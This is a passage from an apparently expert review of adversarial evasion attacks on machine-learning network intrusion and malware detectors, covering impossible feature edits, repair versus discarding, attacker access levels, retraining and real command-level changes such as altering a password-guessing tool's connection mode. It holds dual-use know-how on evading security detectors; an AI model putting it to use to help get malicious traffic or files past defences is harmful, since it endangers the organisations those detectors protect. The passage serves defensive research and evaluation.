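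## Altered network records that match no real traffic

An altered malware file is still a real file even if it crashes, but a feature-space attack on a network detector can produce a row of statistics that no sequence of packets could have generated. The row keeps its "attack" label, so if the detector classifies it as benign, the result counts as an evasion even though no real traffic could match it.

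### How an edit makes a record impossible

The features in a flow record depend on each other because a program computes them all from the same packets. Suppose a connection has four packets of 100, 300, 400 and 1,200 bytes, sent over two seconds. Its record will show a total of 2,000 bytes, a mean packet length of 500, a maximum of 1,200 and a rate of 1,000 bytes per second.

If an attack lowers the maximum to 450 and changes nothing else, the mean is larger than the maximum, which is impossible. If it raises the duration to ten seconds but leaves the rate at 1,000 bytes per second, the record is again inconsistent, because 2,000 bytes in ten seconds is 200 bytes per second.

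An attacker could easily produce a consistent version of the slower flow by sending the same packets at longer intervals. Lowering the maximum packet length is harder because the attacker would have to split the 1,200-byte packet, which also changes the number of packets, their mean length and probably their total length.

Many feature-space attacks come from image recognition, where an attacker can change each pixel independently. One of the simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses the model's internals to find whether raising or lowering each feature would push the output towards the wrong class, then moves each feature in that direction by the same amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps.

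A budget, written ε, limits how much an attack can change each feature. Researchers usually rescale the features so that 0 to 1 covers the range in the training data, so a budget of 0.1 allows a change of a tenth of that range. Suppose the training flows carried up to 10 million bytes, in packets of up to 1,500 bytes. With a budget of 0.1, an attack could raise the total in the example from 2,000 bytes to about a million. It could raise the maximum packet length only to 1,350 bytes, and four packets of that length carry 5,400 bytes in total.

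### When "benign" may be the right answer

Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, applied two popular attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic. They suggest that the resulting misclassifications may come from distorted traffic classes rather than weaknesses in the detector.

An altered record could have the wrong label even if its features are consistent with each other. A flood of requests does harm because so many arrive in a short time. If an attack on the features stretches the flood over several hours and adjusts every other feature to match, the record describes possible traffic, but that traffic is no longer a flood. A detector that classifies it as benign is correct, despite the record's attack label.

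Catillo and colleagues present this as an intuition and an initial warning, so they don't estimate what share of reported evasions to subtract. That share would be difficult to measure because an impossible record has no true class. To label a consistent record, a researcher would have to generate the traffic and check whether it still does harm.

Even a small change can make a network record impossible. If the mean packet length is 500 bytes and the maximum is 510, lowering the maximum by 20 bytes puts it below the mean. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Espindola, Santin and colleagues, 2026) cites the follow-up by Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, *Similarity Is Not Enough* (2026), as evidence that records can fool a detector even when their features contradict each other.

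The same doubt applies to defences. *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2025) uses one attack that edits features and another that alters the traffic itself. It questions whether training on edited features is a suitable way to harden a detector, especially against altered traffic. The hardened detectors' low evasion rates on the CIC-IDS2017 benchmark may therefore not hold against an attacker who alters real packets.

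### Attack success and contradictions on UNSW-NB15

Espindola and colleagues counted how many successful evasions contained a contradiction. They used 4,937 denial-of-service records to attack a small neural-network detector trained on UNSW-NB15. The detector flagged 4,788 of these records before the attack, and the evasion rates below are shares of those 4,788.

The network used 24 timing features and 25 volume features, such as byte totals and packet lengths. Espindola and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD on the timing features alone, the volume features alone and both together. They then applied eight consistency checks:

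- Three checks compare pairs of fields that record the same byte total, for the whole flow and for each direction.
- One requires the variance of packet lengths to equal the square of their standard deviation.
- Three require the mean packet length to lie between the minimum and the maximum, again for the whole flow and for each direction.
- The last applies to flows in which the other side sent no packets, and requires every feature that describes its packets to be zero.

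All the unaltered records passed. The table shows the results at the largest budget, 0.1. The last column, calculated from the published counts, treats every evasion with a new contradiction as a failure.

| Features changed | Attack | Evasion rate | Evasions with a new contradiction | Evasion rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.4% | 58 of 2,942 | 60.2% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 1,618 of 2,872 | 26.2% |
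| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 3,422 of 3,467 | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.3% | 3,894 of 3,895 | 0.02% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 2,867 of 2,910 | 0.9% |
| Both | PGD | 80.8% | 3,865 of 3,871 | 0.1% |

Only one of the 3,895 evasions from PGD on the volume features passed every check, though this attack would seem the most dangerous of the six from evasion rates alone.

The checks hardly test the timing results, which look much better for the attacker. Seven of the eight checks concern only volume features. The eighth covers timing only in flows where the other side sent nothing, and it accounts for every timing violation. In other flows, an altered record could pass even if its average gap between packets were longer than its longest gap.

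A second measure suggests that the timing attacks distorted the data. In the unaltered records, 219 pairs of features were strongly correlated (at least 0.5 in either direction). FGSM on the timing features reversed the sign of 66 of these correlations, while neither attack on the volume features reversed any. When Espindola and colleagues changed the timing and length of real packets and recalculated the features, none of the strong correlations reversed and every recalculated record passed the checks. They caution that these changes weren't matched in strength to the direct attacks, and they didn't measure how often the recalculated records evaded the detector.

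As with broken malware, a correction to the evasion rate has to use the failure rate among evasive samples. In the timing results, PGD introduced a contradiction into 36% of all detected records but 56% of those that evaded. Applying the 36% would give a corrected evasion rate of 39%, rather than the 26% in the table.

The near-zero rates for volume features also need some caution, because the checks are strict. For a flow of 2,000 bytes, two fields that record the total fail if they differ by more than about 0.02 bytes. An attack that changes the variance and the standard deviation separately will almost always break the relation between them, even if the change is tiny. The altered record might fool the detector just as easily if someone corrected the variance afterwards. Counting contradictions can't show whether it would, because trivial mismatches count the same as ones that can't be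 repaired.

### Discarding invalid records or repairing them

A researcher who finds invalid records can discard them or try to repair them, and the choice makes a large difference to the result.

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven attacks against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD and discarded the invalid altered records, those that match no real traffic. Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid, depending on the attack. For most of the attacks, removing them reduced severity, the paper's measure of attack success, by between 52.49% and 99.84%.

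The published filter mostly enforces protocol rules. For example, a record must have exactly one protocol, and its service and connection flag must fit that protocol. The filter doesn't compare means with maxima, so it could accept records that fail the checks on UNSW-NB15.

Discarding invalid records doesn't always lower an attack's measured success. When Grini and colleagues tested the altered records on other detectors, filtering increased one attack's severity against a nearest-neighbour detector by 8.74%. This can happen if the filter also removes failed attempts from the total.

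Repair gives a much smaller reduction. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, mainly study methods that explain a detector's decisions, but they include a test of repaired attacks. They attacked neural networks on NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with full access to the models. A repair program then changed each altered record in a fixed order:

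1. It corrects values that are impossible on their own, such as a negative duration.
2. It restores the order of the minimum, mean and maximum.
3. It reduces any standard deviation that is larger than the range of values allows.
4. It sets fields to zero if they don't apply to the record's protocol, such as TCP flags in a UDP flow.
5. It recalculates fields that depend on others, such as a range from the maximum and minimum.

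At a budget of 0.1, repair reduced the success rate of FGSM from 63.7% to 51.5% and that of PGD from 74.6% to 58.8%, a relative reduction of about one-fifth for each attack. Averaged over all the budgets tested, the relative reduction was smaller, at 9.7% for FGSM and 14.9% for PGD.

Many attacks still succeed after the repair because it makes the features agree with each other but doesn't restore their original values. In the example of the slowed connection, a repair would keep the duration of ten seconds and recalculate the rate as 200 bytes per second. This removes the contradiction, but the record still describes a slower connection than the original, which may be what fooled the detector.

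A repaired record can also remain impossible. In the example where an attack lowered the maximum packet length to 450, below the mean of 500, a repair could raise the maximum to 500, which puts the minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. But if the mean equals the maximum, every packet must be exactly 500 bytes, and the record still gives a minimum of 100. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also distinguish between records that satisfy their rules and records that real traffic could produce, and they tested only the rules. Some of the remaining successes may therefore also rely on impossible records.

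Other details make the repaired rates hard to compare with evasion rates elsewhere. Repair can move a feature further than the budget allows, which may help the attacker. El-Mahmoud and colleagues define the success rate as the share of correctly classified records that the detector misclassifies after the attack. That share could include benign records that the detector now flags, which are false alarms rather than evasions. The published rates are averages over the four datasets, so the rates for individual datasets could differ a good deal.

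### Attacks that obey the rules from the start

In the audit, the attack finishes before the repair begins. The attack may use part of its budget on changes that the repair then undoes, and the repair may cause the detector to flag a record that had evaded it. An attacker who knows the rules could avoid both problems by searching only among valid records. El-Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a different threat from the one they tested and leave it for future work.

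The success rate of repaired records is not an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve, because an attack that searches only among valid records could well do better. If a repaired record evades the detector and stays within the budget, a perfect search would find that record or another that works, though real searches aren't perfect.

AJSMA, the rule-following attack mentioned earlier, learns its rules from the training data by recording which feature values occur with each protocol, as Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. AJSMA and a related attack caused misclassification rates above 95% on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, about as high as on images. When the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features, the success rate was around 50%. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that network constraints don't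 appear to make detectors more robust.

That conclusion is too strong for the rules they used. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) notes that the constraints omit mathematical dependencies between features, and Grini and colleagues make a similar criticism. For example, a record whose values all occur with TCP can still have a mean larger than its maximum. The UNSW-NB15 result may also depend partly on that dataset's artefacts.

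Attacks that respect constraints from the start can also fail. Zaro's evasion rates against tree ensembles, for example, were near zero. How much constraints protect a detector seems to depend heavily on the detector and on which features the attacker can still change.

The surest way to avoid impossible records is to generate traffic and compute the features from it. *Generating traffic level adversarial examples* (2025) partly does this by building valid packet sequences with a traffic generator. In *What is the Problem Space?*, Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026) changed one character in the command for a real password-guessing tool and ran it against a server. A detector that had caught every flow from the original command caught none from the altered one. These flows were real traffic, so impossible records don't always explain a detector's weakness.

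### How much of an evasion rate to discount

The studies support very different reductions in reported evasion rates. On UNSW-NB15, discarding every evasion whose record contains a contradiction removes nearly all of the volume attacks' success, but only 2% of the success of FGSM on timing features. In the audit of four datasets, repairing the altered records removes about a fifth of the attacks' success at the same budget.

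Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers handled invalid records. Discarding an invalid record assumes that the attacker could not have found a valid one nearby that also evades the detector. This often underestimates attackers, since small contradictions are often easy to correct. Repairing the record assumes that the attacker could produce any record that passes the rules, which overestimates attackers because the rules are incomplete and the repaired traffic may no longer do any harm. The studies also used different detectors and checks, so they don't show how much of the gap each assumption explains. Repairing the contradictory records from the UNSW-NB15 study and running them through the same detector again would help separate these explanations.

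Of these figures, a reduction of about a fifth is the best available estimate of how much of the attacks' success depends on contradictions that a simple repair can fix. It comes from one preliminary test of two attacks on neural networks, so it shouldn't be used as a standard correction for other studies. The near-total evasion rates in the CIC-IDS2017 benchmark, for example, came from a different attack, against tree ensembles, and nobody has repaired the altered flows, so there is no basis for lowering those rates to about 80%.

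When a study reports no consistency checks, its evasion rate is best read as a measure of how sensitive the model is to input changes. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) altered features without enforcing protocol rules, and they present the resulting evasions as a weakness of the model, not as proof that an attacker could produce the traffic. When a study does report checks, the evasions that pass are stronger evidence of a real weakness, provided the checks cover the features the attack changed. Evasions that fail the checks are unproven, though some would probably still succeed if the records were repaired to pass.

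## Network detectors: what an outside attacker can see and change

An outside attacker may be unable to find an altered record that passes every consistency check, because the researcher found it using information that no outsider would have. In most experiments, the attacker has at least some of this information, such as the detector's list of features or its verdict on each attempt.

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, list five things an attacker may have: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model, feedback from the detector, and the ability to edit features directly. Their attacker already controls at least one machine on the monitored network, perhaps an infected laptop, but not the detector. An "outside" attacker in this sense may therefore still be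 inside the organisation. They exclude attackers who control the detector, because those attackers could disable it and would not need to evade it.

### What the attacker gets in experiments

| What a researcher may give the attacker | Does an outsider have it? | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the training data | Rarely | A break-in at the organisation or the vendor that stores it |
| The ability to change the training data | Rarely | A detector that retrains on live traffic, though the attacker can't tell what it learns from |
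| The list of features | In part, by guesswork | A copy of the training data that shows the features |
| The model's internals | Almost never | A break-in that reaches the detector and its code |
| The detector's outputs | Usually not | Automatic blocking, or a purchased copy of the same product |
| Direct edits to the features | No | Control of the program that computes them |

These are expert judgements. Apruzzese and colleagues didn't measure how often real attackers obtain each item.

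An outside attacker's access depends partly on who built the detector. If an organisation built its own, the training data and the model are on its network, where a determined intruder might find them. If it bought one, the training data stay with the vendor, but the attacker may be able to buy the same product and test against it.

A detector's features are the easiest part for an attacker to guess, because most flow-based detectors use similar statistics, such as duration and byte counts. But the guess can be wrong, and elShehaby and Matrawy point out that a defender can choose features that are hard to alter.

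Several experiments discussed earlier gave the attacker much more than this:

| Experiment | Model internals | Detector's outputs | Direct edits to features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM on CIC-IDS2017 (Vitorino and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exact search against tree ensembles (Zaro) | Yes | Yes | Yes, within limits |
| FGSM and PGD on UNSW-NB15 (Espindola and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crude edit on UNSW-NB15 (Flood and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
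| Changed password-guessing command (Verkerken and colleagues) | No | No | No |

The near-total evasion rates on CIC-IDS2017 therefore depended on two kinds of help that an outsider doesn't normally have.

### What a NIDS reveals

For their review, elShehaby and Matrawy searched five databases for papers published since 2022 on evasion attacks against machine-learning NIDSs. They screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and excluded papers that covered only defences, poisoning or other kinds of detector. They chose 2022 as the start date because a survey by He and colleagues had criticised earlier work for rarely checking whether altered traffic still did harm.

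They used the results to draw an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it underneath. Some conditions are alternatives, and others must hold together. The tree has two main branches:

- To alter features, the attacker needs access to the feature values inside the NIDS, which an outsider doesn't have.
- To alter packets, the attacker needs only to send them, but the connection must still work, the attack must still do harm, and the attacker must predict how each change to a packet will affect the features.

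Both branches also require up-to-date knowledge of the model. In experiments, the attacker often gets this by querying the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that an outsider can't do this, because a NIDS sends its alerts to the network's operators and returns nothing to the attacker. If nothing happens after an attack, the attacker can't tell whether the detector missed it or an analyst hasn't read the alert yet.

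Apruzzese and colleagues describe three exceptions. An attacker might get into the NIDS's logs or console, though they consider this unlikely. A skilled and well-funded attacker might buy the same product and reproduce the target's network around it. Or the network might automatically block whatever the NIDS flags, which would let the attacker check which connections get through. They call such blocking common, but the attacker has to know that this detector caused it. Each query also sends more suspicious traffic past the network's other defences, and spacing the queries out to avoid notice can take days or weeks.

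elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attacker with enough access to query the NIDS would have no need for sophisticated attacks on its model. That is reasonable for someone who has taken over the system, but not for someone who merely notices that some connections fail. "Outsiders don't see the outputs" is therefore a good default with a real exception for networks that block automatically.

Two of the attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues examine assume different levels of access. Aiken and Scott-Hayward assumed only that the attacker knew some of the features, and reduced detection from 99.9% to 70%, an evasion rate of about 30%. Wu and colleagues let a program learn from the detector's responses, and it evaded botnet detectors almost 80% of the time after a few dozen queries. The two studies also used different detectors and attacks, so the gap between 30% and 80% doesn't measure how much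 feedback helps the attacker.

### Attacks that claim to need no access

The attack tree leaves three routes that elShehaby and Matrawy consider at least partly practical. They found a published example of each, but each has a limitation.

An outside attacker's simplest option is to change traffic blindly, with no knowledge of the detector or feedback from it. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) did this by adding small amounts of random padding to packets. Some changes had no statistically significant effect, and blind changes can make an attack easier to detect.

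An attacker can also train a surrogate model. Debicha and colleagues (2023) did this without querying the target, then altered the duration, packet counts and byte counts of botnet traffic. But their attacker had half of the target's training data, which is a lot to collect by monitoring a network from a few infected machines.

The third route is to infer the detector's behaviour from side effects. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) presents an attack that relies only on indirect observation. elShehaby and Matrawy say the signals include response times, processor use and dropped packets, but warn that these also vary with network load and hardware. An outside attacker may not be able to observe these signals at all. Many NIDSs inspect a copy of the traffic, so their decisions needn't delay or drop anything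 the attacker sends, and processor use is normally visible only to someone with access to the machine.

*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher average evasion rate, 92.78%, for an attack that modifies traffic packet by packet. The paper specifies that the attacker knows neither the detector's features nor its model. But the attack program learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and its reward after each packet depends on the probabilities the detector assigns. The program also receives the flow's features, computed by a function that represents the NIDS's own monitoring stage. It trained for 4,000 episodes, each of which can involve many packets. An outsider would have to collect a huge number of scores that a NIDS doesn't send out, so the 92.78% doesn't measure how often an attacker who can't see the scores or features would succeed.

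The denominator is also slightly unclear. You et al. divide the share of altered traffic that passes by the share of original traffic that the detector caught. This is correct if the first share excludes flows that the detector had already missed. If it includes those flows, the average falls to about 87%.

Building a flow from packets does avoid contradictory records, but it doesn't give the attacker any more access to the detector.

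### When the attacker's knowledge is a day old

An attacker who learns everything about a model may still find that the operators have since retrained it. elShehaby and Matrawy tested how much retraining matters using three detectors trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018: an ordinary neural network, a convolutional network, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two classes with a single flat boundary.

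Each detector was retrained daily on a random sample of all the data so far, with no altered flows added. The attacker had full knowledge of the first day's model and used it to attack that model and the next two versions. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and BIM, a close relative of PGD, and all three edited the features directly. The table shows the share of malicious flows that evaded detection, calculated from the published recall. Before the attack, recall was 1.00 for every detector.

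| Detector | Attack | Same day | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | FGSM | 48.7% | 12.0% | about 6% |
| Neural network | PGD | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Neural network | BIM | 49.9% | 10.5% | 13.7% |
| Convolutional network | FGSM | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional network | PGD | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Convolutional network | BIM | 6.1% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
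| SVM | All three | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The "about 6%" is an estimate based on a recall of about 0.94, which the accuracy and F1-score in that row imply. The paper prints a recall of 0.896 in the same row, which would give 10.4%.

elShehaby and Matrawy discuss the results mainly in terms of accuracy and F1-score, which make the convolutional network look much easier to evade than it was. Its accuracy under PGD fell to 58.4%, although only 8% of the malicious flows evaded it. They had altered the benign test flows too, and the detector flagged about 75% of those. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed gains nothing from false alarms.

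Retraining made the attacker's knowledge less useful, but not steadily. Against the ordinary neural network, the PGD and BIM attacks did slightly better after the second retraining than after the first. After one retraining, all the SVM's scores under attack matched its scores before the attack to three decimal places, which seems a surprisingly complete recovery for one more day of data.

The short attack periods in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 may also exaggerate the benefit of retraining, because a new day of data probably changes a detector more than an ordinary day on a live network would. elShehaby and Matrawy agree that the labels in this dataset have problems, but the cleaning they describe removes outliers rather than correcting labels. They also expect retraining to do little against blind changes, which don't depend on knowing the model.

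### Changing the command

Verkerken and colleagues start from the commands attackers run on their own machines, which every attacker controls. They define a host-space perturbation as any different set of operations, on the same machines, that achieves the same malicious goal. The attacker produces new traffic instead of editing an existing flow, and the features may change a great deal.

They collected 316 papers and read the 201 that used terms for such attacks at least three times. They found none that clearly tested this approach. A possible exception was a 2024 study by Catillo and colleagues, who delayed traffic by changing the attacking machine's network settings.

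Verkerken and colleagues changed a single character in the password-guessing command. That character determines whether the tool makes several guesses over one connection or opens a new connection for each guess. They trained detectors on one version and tested them on the other, using corrected CIC-IDS2017 data and then a home network with more than 35 active devices. The table shows the share of flows each detector caught from the version it was not trained on.

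| Detector | CIC-IDS2017, trained on this attack only | CIC-IDS2017, trained on all attacks | Home network, trained on several guesses per connection | Home network, trained on one guess per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random Forest | 49.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 98.6% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SVM | 0% | under 0.1% | 49.0% | 100% |
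| Neural network | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 100% |

All of these detectors caught more than 99% of the malicious flows of the kind they had trained on, with almost no false alarms. Label errors can't explain the failures, because the new flows came from real password guessing and Verkerken and colleagues had removed the Attempted flows from the training data.

Some of the drop in the benchmark results may come from simulation, because the original test network no longer exists and the new traffic came from a simulated one. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, for example, the Random Forest also missed every flow from the original command when only the simulated network conditions or the operating system changed. Its failure on the new command is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the command itself. The home-network results don't have this problem, because both versions ran between the same two laptops.

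One character had such a large effect because it changed the whole pattern of the connection. One version's connections lasted more than four times as long as the other's. The paper is inconsistent about which lasted longer, but it was presumably the version with more guesses per connection. That version also had 155% more packets from the server.

Zaro's near-zero evasion rates on CIC-IDS2017 are based on the assumption that the server's responses stay fixed. An attacker can change those responses indirectly by running the same attack in another way, and the rates don't cover that case.

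Verkerken and colleagues also tried to imitate the new traffic by editing old records. They multiplied or divided the packet and byte counts by six and updated the features that depend on them. Three of the five detectors caught none of the edited records, although they had caught almost all of the real traffic being imitated. A researcher who relied on the edited records would have reported a 100% evasion rate for those three detectors, when the true rate was close to zero. The edited records were consistent, so the checks described in the previous section would not have caught the mistake.

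Other changes had mixed effects. With two different password-guessing tools, detectors caught no more than about a third of the flows in 14 of 20 combinations of tool, detector and dataset. Detectors trained on port scans still caught 57% to 71% of scans run with other settings, partly because some of the settings produced similar traffic. Changing the number of parallel guesses did not change the flows.

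These detectors were trained on only one way of carrying out each attack, and a commercial product has probably been trained on more. When Verkerken and colleagues added examples of the new traffic to the training data, detection rose above 99.9%. The experiment mainly exposes gaps in the training data. An attacker who doesn't know about these gaps may choose a variant that the detector catches, so the 100% evasion rates are not typical of attempts made without that knowledge.

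elShehaby and Matrawy say in their title that evasion attacks "remain impractical". Their evidence supports this for attacks that need the model's internals or its outputs. It is too strong as a general claim, because an outsider who needs neither can sometimes succeed completely by running the attack differently. They partly concede this themselves, since they consider blind changes the most practical kind of attack. Their doubt is about how consistently such changes work, and the results for port scans suggest that they are right to have it.

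### From an evasion rate to a risk

The risk to an operator depends on which attackers turn up as well as on how often each kind succeeds. Suppose white-box attackers evade the detector in 95% of attempts, attackers with a surrogate in 30% and blind attackers in 5%. Suppose also that they account for 1%, 9% and 90% of attempts. The chance that a random attempt evades detection is then

0.01 × 95% + 0.09 × 30% + 0.90 × 5% = 8.15%.

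These numbers are made up, and none of the studies above measured how common each kind of attacker is, but the calculation still shows which numbers matter. Reducing the white-box rate from 95% to 50% would lower the overall risk only to 7.7%, while raising the blind rate from 5% to 50% would increase it to about 49%. Researchers who want to estimate real risk should therefore focus mostly on the blind rate, which few studies measure.

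Label errors also matter most for the blind rate, because they can raise a low rate more than a high one. Suppose the true blind rate is 2%, but 5% of the flows that the detector flags are harmless traffic labelled as attacks, and 60% of those get past the detector after a blind change. By the formula from the worked example, the measured rate would be 2% + 5% × (60% − 2%) = 4.9%. Most of the apparent evasion would come from wrong labels, and the overall risk would be about 5.5%, not 8%.

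The 8% is also a risk per attempt, and attackers can try again. If each blind attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty will succeed with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The chance of at least one success in twenty attempts has to be calculated separately for each kind of attacker, because a blind attacker remains blind on every attempt. White-box and surrogate-based attackers almost always succeed at least once, and blind attackers do so 64% of the time, which gives a weighted average of about 68%. Using the overall 8.15% for every attacker would incorrectly give 82%.

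Independence is a strong assumption because, in the home network, most detectors caught all or none of the flows from the unfamiliar version. If a 5% evasion rate means that one variant in twenty always works, an attacker who picks a variant at random and repeats it twenty times still has only a 5% chance of success, while one who tries all twenty variants is certain to succeed.

Failed attempts also raise alarms, so how quickly the operators respond can matter as much as the detector. Suppose the operators have a 10% chance of removing the attacker from the network each time the detector flags an attempt. The attacker's chance of success within twenty attempts then falls from 64% to about 33%. If the chance of removal is 50%, it falls to about 10%.

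Most published evasion rates are per flow, while an attack may need many flows. If an attack takes ten flows, each with an independent 95% chance of evading detection, all ten will evade it about 60% of the time, so even a white-box attacker would set off an alert in about two attacks out of five.

### When worst-case testing makes sense

White-box tests remain useful even if few attackers have that kind of access. A white-box attacker can make all the changes that a less informed attacker can, and has more information for choosing among them. If an exhaustive white-box search finds no way past a detector, less informed attackers limited to the same changes won't find one either. elShehaby and Matrawy similarly justify their experiment by arguing that if the simplest kind of retraining helps against a very capable attacker, it should also help against weaker ones.

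Secrecy can also fail, since an employee may leak the model or an attacker may buy the same product. The white-box evasion rate shows how much protection a defender would then have left.

A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists, but not that an outsider could find it. A detector with a white-box evasion rate of 95% could therefore have a blind evasion rate close to zero.

A worst-case label also needs to state whether the worst case applies to the attacker's knowledge of the model, its freedom to change features, or both. In the retraining experiment, the attacker had complete knowledge of an old model, so the results after retraining don't cover an attacker who also knows the retrained model. Zaro's attacker had complete access to the tree ensembles but could make only limited changes to the features. An outsider who uses a different command has no access to the model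 but isn't bound by that limit. The label "white-box, direct edits to 42 features within a fixed limit" makes both the access and the limit clear. A separate rate for an attacker with no access would let an operator judge how much of the weakness an outsider could exploit.

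## Malware detectors: what an outside attacker can obtain and test against

Anyone can install an antivirus product and scan files on a private machine as often as necessary without setting off an alarm at the target. Public scanning services such as VirusTotal return the verdicts of dozens of engines at once. An attacker can't normally install the NIDS that guards somebody else's network, so an outsider sees much more of a malware detector's output than of a NIDS's.

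*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes open, closed and invisible systems. An open system has public code. Users can run a closed system but can't inspect it. An invisible system gives ordinary users so little feedback that they may not know whether it reacted. By these definitions, an antivirus product is closed to its buyers, while a NIDS is usually invisible to outsiders.

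An attacker with a copy of the product still lacks the vendor's training data and usually sees only a verdict, not a score. The vendor may also do some checks on its own servers or monitor programs while they run. In the ransomware test by Song and colleagues, for example, an attacker who had tried the altered files only on one product's offline version would have expected to succeed, but the online version blocked them.

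Testing on a public service also has a drawback for the attacker. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* assumes that defenders train on recent files from platforms open to everyone, so an attacker who uploads a file there may be giving the vendor training data. The attacker in that study knows 10% of the original training data and has to evade both the malware classifier and a second model, which selects the files least like the training data for a human analyst to review. It usually selects 500 files, which is 8% to 12% of the new files, depending on the dataset. An altered file can look benign to the classifier and still be unusual enough to be sent to an analyst.

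### Evasion at four levels of access

Measuring the effect of an attacker's access requires keeping the attack the same and varying only what the attacker knows, as *Android HIV* did in 2018. In all four of its scenarios, the attacker knows which features the detector uses. The attacker may also have the detector's training data, its decisions on submitted apps, or both. An attacker without the training data trains a surrogate model on apps from other public sources.

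Against the Android detector DREBIN, the evasion rate was 99% when the attacker had all this information and 60% when the attacker knew only the feature set. Both rates include malware that DREBIN had already missed before the attack, but this was only about 3% of the test malware, so excluding it barely changes the rates.

The paper also reports attacks on MaMaDroid, a detector that models how an app's functions call one another. The attacks used two methods adapted from image recognition, C&W and JSMA. The table gives the percentage of all test malware that MaMaDroid missed for three of the four classifiers tested.

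| Attack | Classifier | Before attack | Features only | With training data | With decisions | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | Random Forest | 4 | 56 | 58 | 99 | 99 |
| C&W | SVM | 6 | 10 | 27 | 99 | 99 |
| C&W | Nearest neighbours (3) | 11 | 14 | 16 | 64 | 83 |
| JSMA | Random Forest | 4 | 62 | 80 | 72 | 89 |
| JSMA | SVM | 6 | 75 | 96 | 76 | 96 |
| JSMA | Nearest neighbours (3) | 11 | 58 | 78 | 70 | 86 |

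More access never reduced an attack's success, but the two attacks benefited from different kinds of access. Seeing the SVM's decisions raised C&W's success rate from 10% to 99%, but JSMA's only from 75% to 76%. Having the training data helped JSMA more. No single correction to the success rate therefore applies to every attacker who lacks one or the other.

Someone with a copy of an antivirus product is closest to the attacker in the "with decisions" column, but that attacker also knows the feature set, which vendors don't normally publish. C&W with the feature set alone had almost no effect on the nearest-neighbour classifier. The classifier had already missed 11% of the malware before the attack, and the attack made it miss only about 3% of the files it had detected.

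An attack's success against a surrogate can also be a poor predictor of its success against the target. When the attacker could change only 104 of DREBIN's features, 91% of the malware evaded the surrogate but only 9% evaded DREBIN. With 1,450 features, the figures were 97.7% and 74%. An attacker who could test only on the surrogate would have seen similar evasion rates in both cases and could not have told from them that the 104-feature attack would mostly fail against DREBIN.

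These results are old, and the detectors may have learned signs of an app's age, because the malware dates from 2010 to 2012 while the benign apps were collected in 2014. The effect of the attacker's access within each row is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the target detector and test malware stay the same across the row.

### White-box and black-box attacks in 2026

Li and colleagues tested a more modern detector, which its operators retrain every month to keep up with changes in malware. The detector converts each program into an image and classifies the image. The white-box attacker knows the whole model and edits the image directly. The black-box attacker knows only that the detector uses images. This attacker has to submit real program files, receives a malware score for each, and can try up to 240 versions of a file.

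The white-box attack on the undefended detector always succeeded, while the black-box attack succeeded 12.9% of the time. Access alone may not explain this gap, because the choice of detector matters at least as much. When Li and colleagues ran the same black-box attack on MalConv, using the same set of malware, it succeeded more than 90% of the time, so 12.9% is not a typical success rate for an attacker with black-box access. Li and colleagues think the undefended detector resists the black-box attack because it responds mainly to the overall pattern of the image, and the attack changes only small parts of it.

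They also trained eight hardened versions of the detector. The table shows the undefended version and three of the hardened ones. The first three columns of figures are published averages, and the white-box figures use the larger of that attack's two budgets. The last column combines the first and third to estimate the share of all the malware that would go undetected under the black-box attack.

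| Version | Unaltered malware detected | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion | All malware missed under black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% | about 39% |
| Hardened against the white-box attack | 57.5% | 12.1% | 10.2% | about 48% |
| Hardened against the black-box attack, with newer malware | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% | about 34% |
| Hardened against the black-box attack, with older and newer malware | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% | about 70% |

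Hardening a detector against one attack gave little or no protection against the other. A good result against a white-box attacker who edits features is therefore weak evidence that the detector will resist an outsider who can only alter files.

### The common-set rule

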